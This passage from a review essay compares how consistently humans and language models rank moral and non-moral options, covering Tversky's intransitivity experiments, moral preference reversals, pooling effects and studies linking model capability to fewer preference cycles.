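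The original preference may also have been too unstable to support a trade. Repeating the three pairwise questions in new conversations after the series would check this. If the cycle has disappeared, the refusal is not evidence for or against foresight. If the cycle remains but the model refuses even a one-minute delay for any of its preferred plans, the forced choices were probably breaking ties between plans it treats as equally good. Offering "equal" as an answer to the same questions would test this directly.

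## Using human judgments as a baseline

How much a model's cycles matter depends partly on how people answer the same questions. Psychologists have tested people for cycles since the 1950s, mostly with gambles. Tversky listed seven early experiments that found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity, and in 1969 he set out to produce cycles.

### Gambles designed to produce cycles

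Tversky used five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less and added 1 in 24 to the chance, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chance between neighboring gambles and choose the larger prize. He expected the same people to notice the larger difference between the first and last gambles and choose the better chance.

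Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of intransitive preferences. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of five gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Six of the eight had majority choices that fit no ranking, all in the direction Tversky predicted. One student chose the gamble with the larger prize 75% to 85% of the time in all four pairs of neighboring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble only 15% of the time.

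These results show that people can have stable cycles, but they don't show that cycles are common, because Tversky selected both the students and the gambles. The spacing of the gambles also mattered. When he gave 36 other students a short test with three sets of gambles, 13 showed the pattern with the original set, but only 6 did when he doubled the differences in the chance of winning, and 8 when he shrank the differences in prize.

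Tversky also asked students which of two college applicants to admit, based on scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. He tailored the applicants' scores to the thresholds that 15 preselected students had shown earlier. About 31% of triads were intransitive, compared with the 20% he would have expected from noise if weak stochastic transitivity held. None of the students had noticed that their choices were intransitive. Some denied that this was possible, and one said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere."

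### Disputes over the evidence

The 1985 reanalysis described earlier found only one of Tversky's violations significant. A 2005 Bayesian reanalysis, which shared an author with the 1985 one, supported Tversky's conclusion. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the 2005 reanalysis did not consider mixtures of rankings. For example, if a student's tastes change between sessions, their majority choices could form a cycle even though they hold a consistent ranking at every moment.

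The student with the 15% figure is hard to explain this way. With the gambles labeled A to E from the largest prize to the smallest, the student chose A over D 45% of the time, D over E 85%, and A over E 15%. The triangle inequality requires 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 to be at most 1, but it equals 1.15. Six of the ten triads exceed this limit. But with only 20 answers per pair, the standard error of such a sum is about 0.16, so no single triad is strong evidence against a mixture.

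Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalyzed 107 data sets from other experiments, each combining answers from many participants. Twelve fell outside the range that a mixture of rankings allows, but only four did so significantly, fewer than the roughly five false alarms expected from 107 tests at the 5% level. They don't put much weight on this result, because some of the experiments let participants revise earlier choices, so the answers were not independent. A test on combined answers also cannot show whether each participant was consistent.

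Birnbaum's research also casts doubt on Tversky's explanation. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, note that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because his analysis did not allow for participants having different true preference orders. In Birnbaum's 2010 tests, few people's choices fit any version of the threshold rule.

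Whether a participant counts as intransitive can also depend on the measure. A study of brain activity sorted participants using its own numerical index of intransitivity. In a commentary on that study, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) argue that the index does not come from any model of choice, and they reclassify the same participants using weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture test.

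A low count of cycles doesn't prove that a person or a language model has a ranking. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that a chooser who decides among three options by certain random procedures is fairly likely to make transitive choices.

### The main study of moral choices

Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, tested 28 people. The items were violations of moral principles, and Wasson and colleagues later followed this design when they gave models vignettes about seven principles. A person has no token probabilities to read, so the researchers estimated each participant's choice probabilities from repeated trials. They then tested each person separately against three models:

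| Model of one person's choices | Result |
| --- | --- |
| One ranking, followed at least half the time on every pair (weak stochastic transitivity) | Consistent with all 28 people |
| One ranking, with a tight limit on errors | Performed poorly |
| A mixture of rankings | Consistent with all 28 people, and favored by a Bayesian comparison |

Everyone's judgments could have come from a ranking, but people did not follow a single ranking closely. The Bayesian comparison favored the mixture, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. Such a comparison favors models that rule out more possible results, and a mixture usually rules out more than weak stochastic transitivity does, so it has an advantage if both fit everyone.

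Twenty-eight people are also too few to show that moral cycles are very rare. If one person in ten had cycles that the test could detect, a sample of 28 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The two results are compatible because Tversky selected people who seemed likely to have cycles, whereas this study did not.

Wasson and colleagues list the study among those that combine responses across items, conditions or blocks. Combining them could make a person who ranks fairness above loyalty in one set of vignettes and below it in another look like someone with a mixture of rankings. It can also turn sets of answers that each fail a test into a combined set that passes, as it did with the models' results.

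People also appear fairly consistent when they can choose a compromise. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* describes an experiment in which participants decided how many civilians to sacrifice in 21 versions of a war dilemma. Each person answered the set twice, once with the people at risk described as willing participants and once as unwilling. The study concludes that the judgments follow the axioms of rational choice, which include transitivity. But the experiment tested a single trade-off between numbers of lives, so it doesn't show that people are consistent when they choose among seven different principles.

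### When people's moral preferences reverse

People are less consistent when the format of the question changes. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, ran six studies with 719 participants. Most of the studies compared killing one person in a direct, gruesome way to save many people with killing one person indirectly to save only a few.

A conference version, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2023), used a choice task and a matching task. In the choice task, participants said whether directly killing one person to save 100 was more right than indirectly killing one to save 5. In the matching task, one of the numbers was blank, and participants filled in the number that would make the two acts equally right. Someone who answered that the direct killing would need to save 20 people implied that it would be the more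 right act if it saved 100.

| Comparison | Participants | Share favoring direct killing to save 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice against matching, different people | 97 | 60% against 92% |
| Rating against matching, different people | 93 | 53% against 93% |
| Choice or rating against matching, same people two weeks apart | 134 | 53% against 86% |

The last row is the most useful because differences between people cannot explain it. At least a third of the answers must have reversed when the same people returned for the other task. The majority favored the direct killing in every format, though, so a researcher who compared only majority preferences would have missed the change.

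Ratings also depended on whether participants saw the acts separately or together. Participants who saw only one kind of killing rated the indirect act as more right than the direct act (1.32 versus 0.13). Those who saw both rated them nearly the same, with the direct act slightly higher (0.59 versus 0.50). The change between conditions was significant.

Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found the same pattern with cancer programs, where one program saved more patients and the other spared patients a painful symptom. Participants favored the program that saved more lives 85% of the time in matching and 60% in choice or rating. Lemli and Landy excluded answers that expressed indifference, which were much more common in the rating task than in matching.

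These reversals affect comparisons of exchange rates between lives. In a matching task, people state an exchange rate directly, while the rates that Mazeika and colleagues reported come from forced choices. A model's rates from forced choices could therefore differ widely from people's rates in a matching task, even if the model answers every question exactly as people do.

People's choices can also shift when researchers add another option. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) studies attraction effects in ethical decisions, where adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others makes the better one more popular. Differences in how people ranked the options' features explained part of the variation in these effects. GPT-4o's tendency to choose loyalty more often when a third action was available may therefore be a failing that people share.

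### How pooled human answers mislead

A group of individually consistent people can produce a cycle, just as a mixture of rankings can within one model. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that a sample's majority choices could match a predicted cycle on every pair even if no participant's own preferences formed that cycle.

Pooling people's answers can also hide cycles. Suppose 100 people compare three acts in pairs, and each person always gives the same answer to the same question. Sixty rank the acts A, B, C, and the other 40 have cyclic preferences, some in one direction and some in the other. The majority choice on every pair still fits the ranking A, B, C.

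| Group | A over B | B over C | A over C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 people with the ranking A, B, C | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 people who choose A over B, B over C, and C over A | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 people who choose B over A, C over B, and A over C | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All 100 people | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The pooled rates pass the weak, strong and mixture tests, although 40% of the people have perfectly stable cycles. If all those cycles ran in the same direction, the rates would be 100%, 100% and 60% and fail the mixture test. Tversky's violations did run in one direction, but researchers can't count on that unless they have designed the items to produce a particular cycle.

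Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to human Moral Machine answers pooled in this way, and the number of answers varied from pair to pair.

### What a fair comparison needs

People and models need the same items, repeated answers from each individual, the same test and the same treatment of noise. A study of ten acts with 100 answers per pair, as recommended earlier for models, would ask each person 4,500 questions. A smaller design is more practical:

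1. Use five acts, which make ten pairs and keep the mixture test simple, and give people and models the same forced choices in both orders.
2. Ask each person each pair 20 times, spread over several sessions, and mix in as many unrelated comparisons. This makes 400 choices per person, the same number as in Tversky's main experiment.
3. Sample 20 answers per pair from each model in new conversations, or draw them from its token probabilities. Repeat the draw 1,000 times to see how often a study of this size would find that the model passes.
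4. Test every person and every model separately, and compare the share of people who pass with each model's chance of passing.
5. Apply the same rules for ties, refusals and failed comprehension checks to both.

The third step matters because testing a model's exact probabilities is stricter than testing a sample of a person's answers. Suppose a ranking requires a choice rate of at least 50% on some pair and the true rate is 45%. A person who answers twenty times will show a significant violation only about 6% of the time, but a model whose token probability is 0.45 will always fail.

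The 28 people who all passed shouldn't be compared with the 36 of 60 choice sets that passed the weak test in the study by Wasson and colleagues, because the human analysis allowed for sampling error and may have combined answers across vignettes. The closest figure for models is the pooled one, in which four of five passed both the weak and the mixture tests, though the human and pooled model analyses still treat noise differently. Wasson and colleagues don't claim to compare models with a human benchmark, and they leave open whether order and wording affect models more than people.

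No published comparison meets all the conditions, but three come close on some of them.

| Comparison | Same items | Repeated answers from each person | Same test | Same treatment of noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wasson and colleagues' models with the 28 people | Same kind of vignettes and principles | Yes | Similar | No |
| Song and colleagues' Llama models with Tversky's students | Mostly | Yes | Not applied to the students' answers | Similar, with 20 answers per pair |
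| Chawla and colleagues' models with Moral Machine participants | Yes | No | Same mixture model | Partly, since the human counts vary by pair |

Song and colleagues (2025) come closest to the human experiments in the number of answers collected. They gave ten Llama models gambles from Tversky and a later human experiment, showing each pair in both orders and using ten random seeds. Of 600 Bayesian tests, only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, all in chat-trained models.

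The models' task differed slightly from the students', however. The models saw the chances as numbers, which makes small differences harder to ignore. The published list for one set also differs from Tversky's. It includes a 12 in 24 chance of $4.50, which has both better odds and a larger prize than two of the other gambles, a 10 in 24 chance of $4.24 and an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Three of the ten pairs have an obvious answer, which leaves fewer ways for a cycle to form.

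### Differences that remain

Even in a careful study, people remember earlier answers and may repeat them to seem consistent. For this reason, Lemli and Landy separated their two sessions by at least 13 days, and Tversky mixed in extra gambles. A model, by contrast, starts each new conversation without any record of the others.

Repeated questions can also change a person's judgment. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports that people become less inconsistent about morally equivalent cases when they can evaluate them again. A person's twentieth answer may come from more careful thought than the first, or from fatigue. Comparing the early and late halves of each person's answers would show whether their choice rates had drifted. Drift would violate the assumption that the answers are independent draws from fixed probabilities.

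A model that answers with a single digit might be most comparable to a person who has to respond immediately. People usually have time to think, so a reasoning model is a better match for them, although its token probabilities no longer give a usable choice probability. Tversky's students also played one of their chosen gambles for real money, while the models in the gamble study had no such incentive.

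Collecting 1,000 answers from one model is like collecting 1,000 answers from one person, not one answer from each of 1,000 people. The answers can show how consistent that model is, but a claim that models in general are more or less consistent than people would require many models and many human participants.

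## Comparing models of different capability

If cycles become rarer as models improve, a cycle in an older model is weak evidence about its successors. Mazeika and colleagues made the best-known claim that cycles do become rarer. They asked 23 models to choose between outcomes and collected 20 answers for each pair they tested, ten in each order. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, tended to have fewer cycles. The correlation between MMLU score and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.79, and the rate fell below 1% in the largest models.

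Few of their 500 outcomes involve a moral choice. Of the 20 examples they list, 12 describe something that happens to "you", such as receiving a horse or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Most of the rest are news, such as a rise in interest rates. None involves judging which of two acts is worse. The trend could hold for moral judgments too, but their data cannot show that it does.

### What the random baseline shows

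The NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper compares GPT-4o with an imaginary model that answers "A" or "B" at random.

| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Utility-model accuracy | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Log probability of a cycle | −0.484 | −1.61 |
| Probability of a cycle, if the logarithm is base 10 | 33% | 2.5% |

Confidence is the share of answers that go to the more popular option in a pair, averaged over pairs. With 20 answers per pair, random answers score above 50% because they split evenly only about 18% of the time. Utility-model accuracy is the share of held-out choices that the fitted scores predict correctly.

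The logarithm is almost certainly base 10. The paper's chart of cycle rates has an axis labeled log10, and natural logarithms would put the random rate at 62%. That is impossible for ordinary cycles, because at most about a quarter of the triads among 500 items can be circular.

GPT-4o's rate was 2.5%, so the paper's figure of "below 1%" for the largest models does not apply to it. Other large models may have had lower rates, but GPT-4o was one of the most capable models in the study.

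The random rate of 33% is also too high, since coin flips should produce cycles in 25% of triads. An earlier section suggested that ties might explain the difference, but leaving out triads with an evenly split pair gives 25%, and counting an even split as a preference in both directions gives about 40%. The appendix that the paper cites for how it sampled triads covers the study's limitations instead. Whatever raised the random rate may have raised GPT-4o's too, so the ratio between them, about 1 to 13, is safer to cite than either figure.

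### Firm answers produce fewer cycles

Firmer answers produce fewer cycles even when the underlying ranking is no more consistent, as in the earlier example of ten evenly spaced acts. The table adds a third imaginary language model to that example and gives each model's average confidence.

| Gap between neighbors, in log-odds | Average confidence | Circular triads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 78% | 11.5% |
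| 1 | 91% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 97% | 0.25% |

Repeating each question reduces this effect but does not remove it. With 20 answers, the majority is wrong about 13% of the time when a model's true rate of choosing one option is 60%, and about 0.4% of the time when it is 75%.

Across the 23 models, average confidence rose with MMLU score, with a correlation of 0.87. This is stronger than the correlation of about −0.79 between MMLU score and the logarithm of the cycle rate. If confidence and the logarithm of the cycle rate had a correlation of −0.90, confidence would account for the whole relationship between capability and cycles, because 0.87 × −0.90 is about −0.79. If that correlation were −0.7, capability would still have a correlation of about −0.5 with cycles after adjusting for confidence. Mazeika and colleagues do not report the correlation between confidence and cycles, but anyone with their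 data could calculate it.

There are several ways to hold firmness constant:

- Simulate each model from its own fitted scores, as described in the section on counting cycles, and compare the excess over the simulation. If the least firm model in the table had 12% circular triads and the firmest had 1%, the firmest would look far better. But it would have four times as many cycles as its noise predicts, while the other would have almost exactly the number expected.
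- Use half of the answers to sort triads by how firm their three preferences are, and count cycles in the other half. Then compare models only on triads of similar firmness. Using the same answers for both steps would bias the result, because a lucky run of answers makes a preference look firm.
- Count cycles directly from token probabilities. Multiplying every log-odds by the same number makes a model firmer but changes no majority, so the count stays the same.
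- Test for a ranking at several thresholds. Wasson and colleagues used 0.5 and 0.9, but a tester could raise the threshold in small steps and report where each model first fails.

Each of these adjustments can distort the comparison. A model that draws on several rankings also answers less firmly, so if more capable models draw on fewer rankings, adjusting for firmness removes part of a real improvement. Position bias also affects the confidence measure, since a model that always answers "A" has 50% confidence on every pair once the two orders are combined. The adjusted comparison shows whether a model contradicts itself more than its noise would predict. Someone who only wants a model that rarely contradicts itself can use the raw rate.

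### A second study, with real tasks

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested the trend on newer models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of 20 models chose which of two questions it would rather answer, and then had to answer it. In another experiment, models chose between work assignments from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. These choices were not moral judgments, although answering some of the questions required one.

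This design suits a cycle test better than that of the 500-outcome study. The 200 questions formed 20 groups of ten, and each model compared every pair within a group, which gives 2,400 complete triads per model. The choice of pairs did not depend on earlier answers.

On the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67 with a general index of capability) and stronger preferences (0.51). To explain the whole trend in cycles, preference strength would need a correlation of −1.3 with cycles, which is impossible, so it can't explain all of the trend unless the measure of preference strength is very noisy. This is better evidence for a real improvement than the 23-model study offers.

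Position bias is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues randomized the order of each pair and counted cycles from the raw choices, so a model that always picked the first option would show as many cycles as one that chose at random. They repeated the analysis without the models that would choose one position at least 76% of the time between equally attractive options.

| Choices | Models left | Correlation between capability and cycles | p-value |
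| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions to answer | 14 | −0.60 | 0.02 |
| Work assignments | 13 | −0.25 | 0.42 |

With 13 models, the true correlation for work assignments could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.35, so the result is compatible with either no trend or a strong negative one. The result for questions is also less certain than it appears from its p-value, because the rank correlation was not significant (−0.43, p = 0.13).

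Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, arguing that cyclic choices are incoherent whether they come from position bias or from inconsistent values. Those figures are reasonable for predicting what a model will do when it sees each pair once, but they are a poor basis for saying that more capable models have more coherent values, because a tester can cancel position bias by presenting each pair in both orders.

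Reasoning is confounded with capability in this study. The six least capable models all answered without reasoning, while the six most capable either always reasoned or could choose to. Models that reasoned had much less position bias. Given two equally attractive questions, a typical reasoning model would pick its favored position about 63% of the time, compared with 79% for a model without reasoning. For work assignments, the figures were about 64% and 92%. The fall in cycles could therefore come from reasoning, capability, or both.

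### Results that do not follow one trend

Ajayi and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-5.4 with reasoning on and off to separate the effects of reasoning and size. On their ladder test, which checks that a model's win rate never falls as an item improves, the middle size, Mini, scored 54.1% without reasoning and 74.3% with it. Mini beat both the smaller Nano and the larger standard model with and without reasoning. Nano with reasoning also beat the standard model without it, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%, slightly above the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

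They conclude that coherence does not track model scale, and suggest that training a small model to imitate a larger one might make the small one more coherent. But firmness is a problem for their measure too. A model that prefers an unrelated outcome to every step of the ladder passes, because the steps' win rate stays at zero and so never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but the win rate rose significantly along the ladder in only 58.0% of its cases. At least 22% of its ladder comparisons therefore passed without a significant rise. A better comparison would count only the cases where the model's choice changes somewhere on the ladder.

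Reasoning also helped much more on some topics than on others. For the standard GPT-5.4, it raised the score from 56% to 90% on outcomes about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. The religion figures come from one ladder and the life and species figures from four, so they show only that an average can hide large differences between topics.

The best evidence on moral choices that accounts for firmness is the excess shortfall in strong transitivity that Chawla and colleagues measured. It was smaller in Gemma 4 31B than in Gemma 3 12B, but larger in Qwen 3.6 35B than in Qwen 2.5 14B. The newer model in each pair is also larger, so neither age nor size predicts the result.

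Other moral tests give no clearer evidence about the effect of capability. GPT-5.2 came first in the seven-principle study, but the study's five models came from five companies and differ in too many ways to attribute that result to capability. In Seror's test of graded answers, seven models beat random picks. They included Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models available, but some of the seven may have passed by chance.

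On non-moral choices, GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 Turbo in the Dominion experiment fits the trend, but two models are too few to establish one.

Training may matter as much as size. Among the Llama models that Song and colleagues tested on gambles in 2025, all of the substantial evidence against transitivity came from chat-trained models. Ajayi and colleagues found the opposite in GLM-4.5, which was more transitive after chat training, scoring 79.5% compared with 10.1% before it. The Llama result could be explained by chat-trained models choosing more firmly, because a statistical test finds little evidence of violations when a model's answers are all near 50%. The GLM-4.5 result could partly reflect a difference in method. Ajayi and colleagues read the choices of the version without chat training from its probabilities, which can dip slightly from one step to the next, while the chat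 version's repeated answers at a temperature of zero would hide such dips.

### Why scores from different studies do not line up

The measures differ too much to place all these models on one scale. Liu and colleagues used the share of item sets that are free of cycles, which falls for any given model as the sets grow. Random answers would score 75% on sets of three but only 0.2% on sets of seven. A score of 90% on sets of three could therefore come from a much less consistent model than the same score on sets of seven.

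The models are also not independent pieces of evidence. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted scores of more capable models were more alike, which they attribute to overlapping training data. Wang and colleagues found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models in their preferences among types of question. Chawla and colleagues report that even models with different overall rankings can share some of the component rankings in a mixture. If capable models learn similar comparisons from similar text, a cycle that appears in both GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek is weaker confirmation than the same cycle in two unrelated judges. A correlation across 20 models, many from the same few families, rests on fewer than 20 independent cases.

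### Which generations the evidence covers

| Study | Newest models tested | Moral choices | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mazeika and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 | Few | Off |
| Wasson and colleagues | GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 | All | Off |
| Ajayi and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | Few | On and off |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | Depends on the model |
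| Chawla and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 35B | One of four tasks | Depends on the model |

The claim that cycles fall below 1% is based on models released in 2023 and 2024. The newer studies include models from early 2026, but none of the five covers a model released in the second half of that year. The two that test the most capable models, by Ajayi and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, mostly or entirely test non-moral choices. Extending the trend to the latest models, or to moral judgments, is therefore a guess.

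A more conclusive study would use one family of models in three sizes, each with reasoning on and off. With the ten acts, 45 pairs and 100 answers per pair recommended earlier, the six combinations need 27,000 replies. For each combination, the tester would subtract the number of cycles expected from its noise, then compare sizes within each reasoning setting. Repeating the study with a second family would show whether the result depends on one company's training.
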